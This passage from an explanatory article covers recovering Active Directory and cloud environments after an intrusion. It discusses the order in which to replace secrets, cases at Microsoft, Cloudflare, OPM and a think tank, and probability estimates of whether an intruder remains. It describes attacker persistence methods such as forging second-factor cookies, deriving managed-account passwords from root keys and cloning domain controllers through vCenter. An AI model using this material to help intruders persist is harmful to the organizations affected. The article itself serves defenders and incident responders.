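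Seven days is also short because an intruder may stay for months, and every available backup may then contain the intruder's changes. In September, a Microsoft roadmap entry (2026) still listed a 30-day version as in development. Microsoft's *Recoverability Overview* (2026) explains that customers can keep a longer record by exporting snapshots of many settings and storing them elsewhere. Like an old directory backup, a snapshot that the intruder could not alter can serve as a trust anchor.

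Customers of Okta, an American company that sells a competing sign-on service, have fewer recovery options. Okta states that it generally has no backup or rollback tool and advises administrators to write down their settings before changing them. AvePoint (2026) wrote in August that Okta still had no way to restore its settings to an earlier point in time. AvePoint sells backups for Okta, so it has an interest in saying this, but its claim agrees with Okta's own statement.

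### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

Customers could not have repaired the theft of a Microsoft signing key by Storm-0558, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft now calls Antique Typhoon. Microsoft discovered the theft in June 2023. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a US government panel that included industry experts.

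Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and had planned to retire it in March 2021. But it was still replacing its consumer keys by hand. It stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process caused a major outage, so the old key remained valid.

The stolen consumer key should not have opened business or government mailboxes. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the email system's developers wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked which kind of account a key was for. As a result, the key could open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The group read mail at 22 organizations and in more than 500 personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

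The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert it had built on a detailed log of mailbox access, which Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence. The Commerce Department had no such licence, and Microsoft could not supply the records afterwards because it had never collected them. Commerce therefore could not fully assess what it had lost.

Between June 24 and July 3, Microsoft revoked the stolen key and cleared stored data that might have kept tokens signed with it working. It corrected the flaw that had allowed access to business mail with a consumer key. It also replaced other signing keys for both consumer and business accounts, using infrastructure it considered safer. Storm-0558 turned to phishing almost immediately, which suggests that its forged tokens had stopped working. Microsoft could also trace the group by looking for new signatures made with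 the revoked key, which had to be forgeries because its own systems no longer used that key.

How the group obtained the key is still unknown. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and announced in September 2023 that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. According to Microsoft, staff had moved the dump to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 reached it through an engineer's account. But Microsoft had not found a dump containing the key, as it admitted to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November. It did not correct its public account until March 2024.

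The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It considered the loss of a key far more serious when the company doesn't know how it happened, because the company then can't tell whether it has closed the route the thief used. The board also could not rule out that Storm-0558 had obtained other keys.

Later reports have not settled the question. An archived copy from June 2026 shows that Microsoft's page on the investigation had not been updated since March 2024. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) refers only to the methods that Microsoft "suspect[s]" the group used. It also says that Microsoft has strengthened protection by moving its token-signing keys into hardware security modules and replacing them automatically, and that by April 2025 it had moved the consumer signing service to specially isolated virtual machines.

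These measures should make keys harder to copy and limit how long a stolen key remains useful. They can't show which other keys, if any, Storm-0558 took before 2023. Any stolen keys that Microsoft has since revoked no longer work, but customers have to trust Microsoft about which keys it has revoked.

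## Replacing the secrets an intruder may have copied

Microsoft had to replace the signing key that Storm-0558 stole, but an organization has to replace its own secrets. Making everybody choose a new password is the obvious first step, but it leaves many other secrets unchanged, and an intruder can use some of them to obtain the new passwords.

### Why the order matters

A new secret is safe only if the intruder can't read it using any machine, account or older key they still hold. Suppose a company gives every employee a new password on Monday but leaves its service accounts, which programs run under, until Thursday. One of these accounts backs up the domain controllers each night, and the intruder has copied the root key from which Active Directory computes its password. On Monday night they log in as that account, read the new backup and obtain the hash of every new password, so the company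 has to replace all the passwords again.

Staff can prevent this by drawing the secrets as a graph, with an arrow from one item to another wherever the holder of the first can obtain the second. The company's mistake then appears as a chain:

root key → backup account's password → backup of a domain controller → every password hash

ANSSI calls such a chain a control path, and recommends analysing these paths to find persistence as well as misplaced permissions. Staff work down from the top of the graph. Before they replace any secret, they replace or clean everything with an arrow leading to it. In the example, they replace the root key first and the employees' passwords last.

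Encryption creates dependencies that are easy to overlook. Microsoft's sign-on server, AD FS, encrypts its private token-signing keys and stores the key that protects them in an Active Directory container. An intruder who has copied the protecting key and later obtains the server's encrypted settings could read a token-signing key that staff created after the break-in. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-56155* (2026) describes updates that look for unsafe permissions on this container and, since October 13, 2026, correct them by default. Correcting the permissions prevents further unauthorized access to the protecting key but doesn't invalidate copies already made.

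Some graphs contain a loop. For example, a secrets manager, a program that stores passwords and keys for other programs, may hold the password of the administrator who runs the secrets manager's server. If staff replace only the password, the intruder can read the new one through the secrets manager, and if they replace only the secrets manager, the intruder can read it using the old password. Staff have to break the loop by building a new server from clean installation files and setting its first password by hand at a clean workstation.

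### What a mass password reset leaves intact

Resetting employees' passwords does not change the krbtgt key or the secrets below, because they belong to machines, services, or the second login check.

| Secret | What a stolen copy still opens | How staff replace it | Supported replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification-authority key | Logins by certificate as any user | Create a new key, reissue certificates and stop trusting the old authority | Yes |
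| Root key for managed service accounts | Every account whose password comes from it | Create a new root key, then rebuild the accounts | Yes |
| Domain backup key | Encrypted data belonging to any user in the domain | Move to a new domain, or rotate the key where Windows allows it | Not before 2026 |
| Trust password | A route from one domain into another | Set the same new password on both sides | Yes |
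| Recovery-mode password | Emergency administrator access to a domain controller | Set a new one on each controller | Yes |
| Synchronization account | In some configurations, every user's password hash | Give the account a new password | Yes |
| Multi-factor seed | One user's login codes | Enrol the user again | Yes, in the product |
| Multi-factor integration key | The second check at the connected service | Create a new key and install it on the service | Yes, in the product |

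A certification authority signs certificates, which let a person or machine log in with a private key instead of a password. An intruder who has copied the authority's own key can make a certificate in anyone's name. Staff need to create a new key and remove the old authority from the list of those that domain controllers accept for logins. Before they remove it, everyone who logs in with a smart card needs a new certificate. Renewing the old authority's certificate with the same key doesn't help, because the intruder's copy would still work. Staff also can't revoke the intruder's certificates one by one, because the authority has no record of them.

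Removing an authority from the list has become more reliable. Domain controllers used to accept some login certificates from authorities that were not on it. A Microsoft update in April 2025 recorded these logins but still allowed them. Domain controllers have rejected them since October 2025, and Encryption Consulting, a company that sells certificate services, says administrators no longer have a setting to bypass the check.

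Programs can run under managed service accounts, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend because Active Directory gives each one a 120-character password and changes it automatically. But domain controllers compute those passwords from a root key that does not change periodically. Yuval Gordon, a security researcher, found that a thief with the root key can work out the password of every account associated with it. Automatic changes don't keep the thief out, because the thief can compute each new password too.

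To replace a root key, administrators add a new one and wait until it has reached every domain controller. They can set a later start time to allow for this, as Microsoft's *Create the Key Distribution Services KDS Root Key* explains. The new key does not change passwords derived from the old one, so ANSSI calls for renewing all managed accounts in Tier 0 afterwards, and CISA's *Rebuild Group Managed Service Accounts (gMSA) CM0135* calls for rebuilding the accounts. Grafnetter (2026) demonstrated in *KDS Root Keys and Where to Find Them* that the same root keys can also unlock some encrypted disks and certificate files, which staff would have to protect again under the new key.

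The synchronization account belongs near the top of the graph because in some configurations it can copy every password hash in the domain. ANSSI also lists the account of the server that sends updates to the domain controllers. An intruder who controls either account can undo a reset of everyone else's password.

Changing a trust password takes coordination because two domains share it. ANSSI's procedure is to set the new password on the inbound side and then enter the same one on the outbound side. If the other domain belongs to a supplier or a subsidiary, its administrators have to take part.

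ANSSI does not require every replacement in every recovery. Its quickest scenario, which restores only critical services, leaves out the root keys for managed accounts, and only its most thorough scenario includes the recovery-mode passwords. An organization that keeps its old domain controllers under the quickest plan could leave an intruder with a working recovery-mode password on each of them. Changing these passwords takes little time, so there is little reason to wait.

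A copied directory also contains secrets that are easy to forget. According to SpecterOps' *Juicing ntds.dit Files to the Last Drop* (2025), one stolen database can yield the local administrator passwords of individual computers and the recovery keys for their encrypted disks. Staff should replace the passwords before the recovery keys, because the passwords can let an intruder straight back onto a computer, while the keys matter mainly if the intruder can also get hold of the disks.

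### The domain backup key

The hardest secret to replace is the domain's DPAPI backup key, which most administrators never use. Windows encrypts some of each user's data, such as saved passwords and private keys, with a key derived from the user's password. The domain keeps the backup key so that this data can still be decrypted if the user forgets that password. Microsoft's *DPAPI backup keys on Active Directory domain controllers* warns that anyone with the backup key can decrypt this data for any user in the domain, even after the user changes their password.

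In a September 2025 version of that page, Microsoft explained that Active Directory generated the backup key only once, when the domain was created, and that there was no officially supported way to change it. Microsoft advised victims whose key had leaked to create a new domain and move their users there. SANS, an American security-training organization, calls this guidance "unambiguous and extreme" and sees no way to make the old domain secure again.

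Taken literally, the advice to create a new domain applies to every theft of an Active Directory database, because the database contains the backup key. However, Microsoft's forest recovery guide suggests resetting passwords instead when a domain controller's contents have leaked. ANSSI's list of secrets to renew omits the backup key, although ANSSI tells staff to remove any unauthorized control over it.

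Microsoft has since begun to offer a way to replace domain backup keys. A Windows 11 preview update of January 29, 2026 added a feature for managing them, according to BornCity's *Windows 11 24H2* (2026). In February, Microsoft (2026) announced that administrators could set how often the keys rotate automatically. The Windows policy *Set the DPAPI backup keys rotation period* has a default of 90 days and lets administrators turn rotation off.

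However, domain controllers run Windows Server, not Windows 11, and the feature does not appear in Microsoft's *February 10, 2026—KB5075899 (OS Build 26100.32370)* (2026), the notes for that month's Windows Server 2025 update. Administrators should confirm that their controllers are generating new keys before relying on the policy. The policy's text also covers only the creation of new keys and does not mention data that Windows has already protected under an old one.

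Neither rotating the backup key nor building a new domain can make copied data secret again. However, SpecterOps' *DPAPI Backup Key Compromise Pt. 1* (2025) explains that an attacker with the backup key also needs the encrypted data and the user's master key, an intermediate key that protects the data and that the backup key can unlock. The backup key therefore does not log anyone in by itself, and it is most dangerous to users whose files the intruder has already taken.

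Microsoft's second reason for moving to a new domain is that a thief with this key probably had administrator access and may have left back doors. A rebuild through a pivot domain controller addresses much of that problem. For a large organization, the theft of the backup key alone probably doesn't justify a new domain. It makes more sense to replace the passwords and private keys that users had saved, starting with those of administrators. If rotation is available, staff should create the new backup key first so that the replacements aren't protected under the old one.

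### An old key and fresh passwords at a think tank

Between late 2019 and July 2020, Steven Adair's firm Volexity dealt with three intrusions at an American think tank, all by the group behind the SolarWinds campaign. Volexity's *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020) does not name the think tank. The intruders wanted the email of a few executives, policy experts and IT staff. When Volexity first found them, they had been in the network for several years and had installed several back doors. The intruders returned after Volexity removed them from the network.

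Volexity had almost finished removing the intruders a second time when it noticed them reading a mailbox that should have required a second login factor. Reuters reported in *Experts who wrestled with SolarWinds hackers say cleanup could take months* that they had gone past "recently refreshed password protections like they didn't exist". The mail server had recorded a correct username and password but no second-factor check. The server for Duo, the multi-factor product, had recorded no attempt to log in to that account.

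Volexity examined the mail server's memory and ruled out a hijacked session. The intruders had taken from the server the secret key that connected it to Duo, which let them produce a cookie, a small piece of data that a browser sends with its requests. The server accepted this cookie as proof that they had completed the second check. Nobody had replaced the key when the passwords changed.

The intruders needed a password as well as the integration key, and Volexity does not explain how they knew the current one. It warns victims against choosing new passwords that resemble the old ones, such as Summer2020! after Spring2020!, so the intruders may have guessed it. Or they may have captured it on the mail server, where employees typed their passwords. In that case the think tank would have broken the ordering rule twice, by keeping an old key and by entering new passwords on a machine that the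 intruders could still read.

Accounts differ on how the group got back into the network for the second intrusion. In a 2020 post, Volexity attributed it to a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail software. Kim Zetter wrote in a *WIRED* article, excerpted in Longreads' *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply Chain Hack Ever* (2023), that the intruders returned through a back door they had planted three years earlier. They may have used both. Either way, the Duo key explains only how they passed the second check. In the third intrusion, they came in through the think tank's copy of SolarWinds Orion.

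Neither Volexity nor Schneier (2020), in *How the SolarWinds Hackers Bypassed Duo’s Multi-Factor Authentication*, considered the bypass a flaw in Duo. Several commenters on Schneier's post disagreed, arguing that a server that only checks the second factor should not hold a secret that can also forge one. With public-key cryptography, the server could hold a public key, which cannot be used to forge one, while the private key stayed with the provider or on the user's device.

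The readers have a point, because the design they favored would have left one fewer secret to replace. An intruder with full control of the mail server could still have read the mail stored there, but would have lost this way of returning later. For a victim in the middle of a recovery, Volexity's lesson is the practical one: replace every secret that connects one system to another. The provider may be unable to replace them for the victim. Duo's documentation, as quoted by one reader, told customers of one product to generate this kind of key themselves and keep it secret even from Duo.

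### Keys outside the directory

Programmers and servers use many secrets that Active Directory does not manage. SSH, the usual way to log in to Linux servers, lets users log in with a private key instead of a password. Each server keeps a list of the public keys it accepts. If an employee makes a new key pair, the old one still works on each server until someone removes its public key from that server's list. Staff also have to check the lists for keys that the intruder added. Some organizations instead use SSH certificates, which an internal authority signs and which can expire within hours. The authority's signing key is then near the top of the graph, and staff have to replace it on every server that trusts it.

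Cloud access keys let programs use a provider's storage and computing services. Creating a new key usually leaves the old one active, so staff have to disable it separately. An intruder may also have used the old key to obtain temporary credentials or create a new account, either of which may still work after staff disable the key.

Staff first take back control of who can read the secrets manager, then replace the secrets in it. An intruder who could open all of it may have copied every password and key inside, so changing the password to the secrets manager protects only the secrets that staff add later.

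Build systems, which turn programmers' code into finished software, often hold keys for installing software on live servers. Anyone who can edit a build job may be able to make it reveal those keys, so staff should rebuild the system and review its jobs before giving it new keys.

Code-signing keys are harder to retire because other people's computers rely on the signatures. Revoking an old key entirely may prevent customers from running software the company legitimately signed years ago. If the company still accepts old signatures, it needs a reliable record of when each was made, or the thief could pass off new malware as old software. Some devices accept only updates signed with the old key. For these, the company must use the compromised key once more to deliver its replacement, and the thief may be able to send them an update first.

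### Four missed credentials at Cloudflare

On October 18, 2023, Cloudflare, an American company that delivers and protects websites, learned that intruders had obtained some of its credentials through a breach at Okta, its sign-on provider. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare meant to replace all of the thousands of leaked credentials on its list but missed one access token and three service accounts.

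The token gave remote access to the company's Atlassian system, which held its internal wiki and its Jira database of bugs and tasks. One of the accounts had administrative rights in Jira, another had access to the source code, and the third gave access to a separate Amazon cloud environment with no customer data. Cloudflare had not replaced any of these four credentials because it mistakenly believed nobody used them.

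That belief was a poor reason to skip them. An intruder can use a forgotten credential as well as one in regular use, and if a credential really is unused, staff can disable it without breaking anything. If they are unsure, disabling it also shows whether a program still depends on it.

The intruder began probing on November 14. They could not get past Cloudflare's Okta login page or into its customer dashboard, but the next day they got into the Atlassian system. They searched the wiki for terms such as "secret" and "token", and opened 36 of about two million Jira tickets, including ones about replacing secrets and responding to the Okta breach. On November 16, they created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, so that they would still have access if Cloudflare disabled the one they had stolen. They later installed remote-control software, looked at 120 of the company's 11,904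 code repositories and copied 76 of them onto the Atlassian server. Cloudflare could not tell whether the copies had left its network, so it assumed that they had.

An automatic alert warned Cloudflare of the intruder on November 23, two minutes after they added the stolen Jira account to an administrators' group. Cloudflare disabled that account 35 minutes later and found the fake employee account 48 minutes after that. By November 24, the intruder had lost all access. CrowdStrike, a security firm that Cloudflare hired to investigate separately, found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

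The clean-up was far larger than the original task. Cloudflare replaced all of its production credentials, more than 5,000, and examined 4,893 systems for signs of intrusion. It reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network. It also sent the equipment from a new data centre in São Paulo back to the manufacturers, who found nothing wrong, and replaced it anyway. The work was the company's highest priority for more than a month. Prince and colleagues believed the intruder had reached very little, but they wanted to be sure nothing in the stolen documents could help the intruder return.

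### The chance of missing one

If "thousands" meant 4,000, Cloudflare's staff missed one credential in a thousand, which is not especially careless. If staff have an independent chance *p* of missing each of *n* secrets, the chance that they miss at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for 5,000 secrets.

| Chance of missing each secret | Average number missed | Chance of missing at least one |
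|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 39.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

To keep the chance of missing even one secret below 1 percent, staff would need an error rate below about one in 500,000. People working through a spreadsheet at the end of a crisis cannot be that accurate.

Real mistakes are correlated. Cloudflare missed all four of its credentials for the same reason, and a team that overlooks one server will probably overlook every key on it. Suppose the 5,000 secrets sit in 500 groups of ten, and staff have a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing each group entirely. The chance of missing anything falls to 39 percent, but each missed group leaves the intruder ten secrets, so the average number missed is still five.

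A second team could check everything again to catch secrets the first team missed, but it should start from different evidence, such as login records or a search of the servers themselves. Two teams that work from the same inventory will both miss whatever it omits. If each team missed one secret in a thousand and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in a million.

An intruder may need only one secret that staff failed to replace, and can try thousands of stolen credentials automatically. At Cloudflare, the intruder had a few logins rejected but still found credentials that worked.

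### Automatic expiry and shorter lists

A credential with an expiry date stops working even if nobody remembers it. Cloudflare's four credentials were still valid on November 14, 27 days after the Okta breach. A two-week lifetime would have made them useless by then, provided the intruder could not renew them.

If a program can renew an expiring credential without any other proof of its identity, an intruder with a copy can renew it indefinitely. Renewal should therefore require something the intruder did not copy, such as a key held in the machine's hardware. Expiry helps only after staff have replaced the keys of the system that issues the credentials.

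Some secrets at the top of the graph can't expire every few days because too many machines rely on them. Staff have to track these by hand, but there may be only a few dozen. If there are 50, and staff have a 1-in-1,000 chance of missing each, the chance of missing at least one is 4.9 percent. Shortening the list from 5,000 to 50 helps as much as making staff a hundred times less likely to miss each secret.

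Automatic checks can help with secrets that do not expire on their own. AWS's *secretsmanager-secret-periodic-rotation* (2026) describes a rule that flags any secret in Amazon's secrets manager that has not changed within a set period, 90 days by default. The rule cannot find a password that a programmer pasted into a file elsewhere. It also checks only how old a secret is, so a secret that staff replaced the day before an intruder copied it would pass for almost three months. After a break-in, staff need to compare the date of each secret's last change with the date the intruder lost access.

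Automatic replacement also does not cover every key. AWS's *cmk-backing-key-rotation-enabled* notes that Amazon's key service does not automatically rotate asymmetric keys, which have separate private and public halves. Digital signatures generally use such keys, so an organization that signs software with one has to plan that key's replacement separately.

Cloudflare had to replace secrets in bulk again in 2025, after intruders copied its customer-support records from Salesforce, a company that hosts customer databases. This time, customers had pasted the exposed secrets into support tickets, where no inventory would have listed them. Cloudflare searched the copied records and found 104 of its own API tokens, which let programs control a customer's Cloudflare services. It replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them.

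The search could find only secrets that Cloudflare knew how to recognize. A customer might also have sent a log containing a password for another company's service, which Cloudflare could not reliably identify or change. Cloudflare therefore told customers to treat anything they had ever shared through support as compromised and to replace any credentials it contained.

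## Judging whether the intruder is gone

After rebuilding its directory and replacing its secrets, an organization has to decide whether the intruder is gone. Investigators can't observe an absence directly, so they can only estimate what an intruder who was still inside would probably have done by now, and their own chances of having noticed it.

### What each kind of evidence supports

If investigators know how the intruder got in, staff can close that route. This is only weak evidence that the intruder is gone, because they may have opened other routes since. If investigators don't know how the intruder got in, they have good reason to worry that the route is still open. Microsoft faced this problem after the unexplained theft of its signing key.

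A complete timeline is better evidence. It accounts for every machine the intruder reached, every account they used and how they obtained each credential. The CISA, NSA and Canadian Centre for Cyber Security report *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025) describes an intrusion with gaps in its timeline. On April 11, 2024, Chinese state-sponsored intruders entered a victim's web server through a back door already on it and copied the directory database from a domain controller. The next day they used a second service account to copy the database from another domain controller, deeper in the network. They also took cryptographic keys from the victim's AD FS sign-on server.

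The investigators could not tell how the intruders first got into the web server, when they installed the back door, or where they found the second account's credentials. If those credentials came from a computer missing from the timeline, staff will probably leave that computer out of the rebuild too.

Reinstalling a machine from clean files is strong evidence that the intruder is gone from that machine, unless they have hidden something in its firmware. The intruder may still be on machines that staff did not reinstall, which often include firewalls, remote-access devices and the servers that manage virtual machines.

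A search by a second team can add a great deal if it could find what the first team missed. Suppose investigators put the chance that an intruder remains at 30 percent, and each team would find a remaining intruder 70 percent of the time. If the first team finds nothing, the chance falls to 11 percent. If a second team, equally skilled but working from different evidence, also finds nothing, it falls to 4 percent. If both teams read the same logs, the chance may stay close to 11 percent.

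### Two intruders at the Office of Personnel Management

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) manages human resources for the federal government. In 2014 it also held the background checks of people who had applied for security clearances. Its failed attempt to evict an intruder is unusually well documented because the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee investigated it for a year and published a 241-page report, *The OPM Data Breach* (2016).

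On March 20, 2014, US-CERT, a federal computer emergency team, warned OPM that data was leaving its network. According to CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack*, OPM then watched the intruder for two months, with help from the FBI, the NSA and others, to understand the intruder's movements. The committee calls the intruder Hacker X1.

By late May, X1 was getting close to the background checks and had installed keyloggers on several database administrators' workstations. Jeff Wagner, OPM's director of information security operations, told the committee that "the risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone". Staff planned the expulsion for a holiday weekend and called it the "Big Bang". They reset administrators' accounts, made new accounts for users whom X1 had compromised, and took the compromised systems offline. They were confident that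 these steps had removed X1, which may well be true.

But another intruder, Hacker X2, had been in the network for almost three weeks. X2 had logged in with credentials from KeyPoint, a contractor that ran background checks for OPM, then installed malware and a back door. The Big Bang left this access in place. Krebs on Security (2016) and Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) give the committee's account of what followed.

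| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2014 | X2 logs in as a KeyPoint employee |
| May 27, 2014 | OPM carries out the Big Bang against X1 |
| July and August 2014 | X2 copies background checks covering 21.5 million people |
| December 2014 | The intruders copy 4.2 million personnel records from an Interior Department data centre |
| March 26, 2015 | They begin to copy the fingerprints of 5.6 million people |
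| April 15, 2015 | OPM finds its first sign of X2 |

All the thefts in the table happened after the Big Bang. OPM noticed X2 when a contractor's employee traced outgoing data to an internet address registered to "Steve Rogers", Captain America's real name. A detection tool from the security firm Cylance then found malware throughout the network.

### The inference that failed

OPM had good evidence that it had found and removed X1, but it wrongly treated this as evidence that no other intruder was there. Jason Chaffetz, the committee's Republican chairman, said officials thought they had one intruder when they had two, according to Dark Reading.

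OPM had learned a lot about X1's habits and tools in two months of observation, but this did little to help it recognize someone who logged in as a contractor. The lack of other alerts was also weak evidence that no other intruder was present, because OPM could see little of what happened on its network. It had begun to record traffic in and out of the background-check system only that March, according to Nextgov, and a committee staffer said its monitoring was still too limited in May to catch X2 installing malware.

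The Big Bang's design relied on the same assumption. OPM replaced the accounts it knew X1 had compromised, and it had no reason to suspect KeyPoint's. Resetting every account, including contractors' accounts, would probably have made X2's stolen password useless, although X2 might still have returned through the back door. The committee also found that 99 percent of users needed only a password to log in. It concluded that requiring a second factor when OPM first learned of the threat could have significantly delayed or limited the theft.

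The House Oversight Committee judged the 2014 and 2015 breaches likely connected and possibly coordinated, although OPM told the public they were unrelated. X1 had taken manuals describing OPM's systems, so if the two intruders shared information, X2 could have used those manuals even after X1 was gone.

The House Oversight Committee's Democrats rejected the report. In *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016), they objected that the report neglected the role of contractors, whose security requirements were inadequate, and unfairly blamed Donna Seymour, OPM's former chief information officer. They said tools Seymour had deployed discovered the breach, and that it was inaccurate to credit a private company that was demonstrating its product. They also pointed out that nobody in the intelligence community had detected the intruders. OPM complained that the report did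 not fully reflect its progress since the breach.

These objections concern who deserved blame and credit. They do not contradict the committee's account that X2 was present during the Big Bang, and the Democrats emphasized stolen contractor credentials, which supports that account.

### The arithmetic of silence

OPM went more than ten months after the Big Bang without noticing X2. To see how much reassurance a quiet period should give, let *p* be the probability that an intruder remains just after the eviction, and let *d* be the chance that defenders would detect a remaining intruder in any one month. There are two ways to get *n* quiet months. Either an intruder is present and defenders miss them every month, which has probability p(1−d)ⁿ, or no intruder is present, which has probability 1 − p. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an intruder is still there:

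P(present | n quiet months) = p(1−d)ⁿ / [p(1−d)ⁿ + 1 − p]

Suppose that *p*, the probability that the intruder is still present when monitoring begins, is 0.3. If defenders have a 20 percent chance of detecting a remaining intruder each month, the chance of missing them for six months is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. After six months without a detection, the probability that the intruder is still present is 0.079 / (0.079 + 0.7), or about 10 percent. If the monthly chance of detection is only 2 percent, the chance of missing them for six months is about 89 percent, and the probability that they are still present is about 28 percent.

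| Monthly chance of detection (d) | After 6 quiet months | After 12 | After 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 24% | 19% | 11% |
| 2% | 28% | 25% | 21% |
| 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

With good monitoring, ten months without a detection bring the chance that the intruder remains below 5 percent. If *d*, the monthly chance of detecting an intruder who is still present, is only 2 percent, reaching that level takes 104 months. At that detection rate, a single search with a 70 percent chance of finding the intruder would, if it found nothing, lower the chance as much as five years of waiting.

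The answer also depends on a realistic estimate of *d*. If OPM had started from a *p* of 0.3 and believed its *d* was 20 percent, after ten quiet months it would have put the chance of an intruder at 4 percent, even though X2 was in the network the whole time.

### Why the chance of detection is hard to know

The formula assumes that *d* stays the same from month to month. But defenders usually detect an intruder by what the intruder does, so an intruder can bring *d* close to zero by doing nothing.

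Some malware is designed to wait months before contacting its operators. BRICKSTORM is a back door that suspected Chinese espionage groups have used against American law firms, technology companies and others. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, has investigated these intrusions since March 2025. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes one copy with a built-in timer that stopped it from contacting its operators until a set date months in the future. The intruders installed it on an internal server after the victim had begun investigating. Anyone who monitored the victim's internet traffic for the next month or two would have seen no sign of this program.

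If *p* is still 0.3 and *d* is still 20 percent, but a remaining intruder has an even chance of having gone dormant and defenders cannot detect a dormant one, then the chance that an intruder is present after six quiet months is 21 percent instead of 10. While the dormancy lasts, the chance never falls below about 18 percent, however long defenders wait. The same calculation applies to an intruder on a device that nobody monitors, because defenders who miss them one month will miss them the next for the same reason.

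Figures on how long intruders stay hidden give a rough idea of *d*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median intruder stayed for 14 days before discovery, up from 11 a year earlier. In espionage cases, the median was 122 days, which implies a *d* of about 16 percent if the monthly chance of detection is constant. For BRICKSTORM, Yoder and colleagues give an average stay of 393 days, which implies a *d* of about 8 percent. At 8 percent, six quiet months would only reduce a 30 percent chance that the intruder is still present to 21 percent.

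Even these estimates are probably too high. Mandiant's figures include only intrusions that someone eventually discovered, so they omit the best-hidden intruders. Kutscher also reports that organizations detected the first evidence themselves in only 52 percent of cases, so a defender's own monitoring contributes only part of *d*. At OPM in 2014, for example, the warning came from US-CERT. An intruder who has survived an eviction will probably also be more careful afterward.

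An organization can test its monitoring by hiring specialists to imitate the intruder and counting how often its staff notice. The count is better than guesswork for estimating how likely staff are to catch the methods the specialists try, but it does not cover methods that nobody thought to imitate.

### When the logs are shorter than the intrusion

Many organizations keep detailed logs for 90 days. When they discover an intruder who has been inside for longer, they can't look up how the intruder got in. The table compares several intrusions with three log retention periods, assuming that the logs are otherwise complete and that staff preserve them on the day of discovery.

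| Length of stay | Days missing with 90 days of logs | With one year | With two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Mandiant's median for 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 122 days (median for espionage) | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 393 days (BRICKSTORM average) | 303 | 28 | 0 |
| 510 days (the victim first entered by April 2024) | 420 | 145 | 0 |

In the average BRICKSTORM case, 90 days of logs cover less than a quarter of the intrusion. The missing part includes the original break-in and probably the early password thefts. Yoder and colleagues confirm that in many of these cases, evidence of the break-in was gone by the time Mandiant arrived. The last row shows the intrusion with gaps in its timeline, in which the intruders kept access until at least September 3, 2025.

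Kutscher recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days and sending those from network devices to central storage. Longer retention helps only with events that were recorded. BRICKSTORM's operators favour appliances, such as firewalls and remote-access devices, because these cannot run ordinary security software and often do not send their logs anywhere. The appliances also have little storage, so they may hold few traces to examine. Mandiant (2026) attributes much of the rise in its global median to intruders who hid on such devices.

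Some traces of an intruder outlast the main logs. Windows servers keep a separate record of which accounts and addresses have connected to them, and Yoder and colleagues note that it often goes back much further than the ordinary event log. Old backups can also preserve evidence. In several cases, the intruders had deleted the BRICKSTORM back door from a machine, and investigators found it only by examining backup images made while it was still there. A machine that is clean today may therefore have held a back door months ago, and every secret that has passed through it since then needs to be replaced.

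### BRICKSTORM and the rebuilt domain controller

BRICKSTORM also shows how an intruder could survive a careful rebuild of Active Directory. Its operators consistently target VMware vCenter, a program that manages an organization's virtual machines. In at least two cases they used it to clone important servers, including domain controllers, sign-on servers and stores of passwords. They never switched the clones on, so the security software on them never ran, and they soon deleted each clone.

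Suppose a company builds new domain controllers as virtual machines, cleans the directory on a pivot and replaces every secret, but leaves an infected vCenter server in place. The intruder can clone a new domain controller and read the new password hashes and krbtgt key from the copy. Analysts could inspect the new controller and find nothing wrong. ANSSI's method of listing everything that can control a domain controller would put vCenter in Tier 0 and on the list for reinstallation, but only if staff follow the method in full.

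Yoder and colleagues advise investigators to begin with an inventory of appliances, including ones the organization meant to retire and forgot. They advise against relying on lists of known malicious addresses and files. Mandiant had not seen the intruders reuse an internet domain or a copy of the BRICKSTORM malware across victims, so a search for indicators from earlier victims could miss an active intruder. Rules that look for patterns shared by different versions have worked better, and several of Mandiant's customers found BRICKSTORM by running such rules over their backups. But the malware keeps changing, and the US and Canadian agencies that published signatures based on eight samples in early December 2025 added three more samples two weeks later, two of them written in a different programming language.

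### Alarms on secrets that nobody should use

Defenders can set traps for an intruder instead of waiting for a mistake. ANSSI recommends an alarm on Active Directory's built-in administrator account. This account should be used only in emergencies, so defenders should investigate any login to it immediately.

After an organization replaces a password or key and updates the programs that use it, any attempt to use the old one comes from either a program it missed or someone with a stolen copy. CISA therefore tells agencies to watch for failed logins after they change the credentials that control routers and other network devices. Microsoft similarly searched for new signatures made with the key that Storm-0558 had stolen.

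Alarms that go off when someone tries an old password are easy to set up, and a real one is strong evidence that someone holds a stolen secret. It does not prove that they are still inside, since they may be trying the password from the internet. The alarms also produce many false reports at first, because programs that staff overlooked keep using old passwords. They miss an intruder who realizes that the organization has changed its secrets and doesn't try the old ones, or who has a working back door and needs no password.

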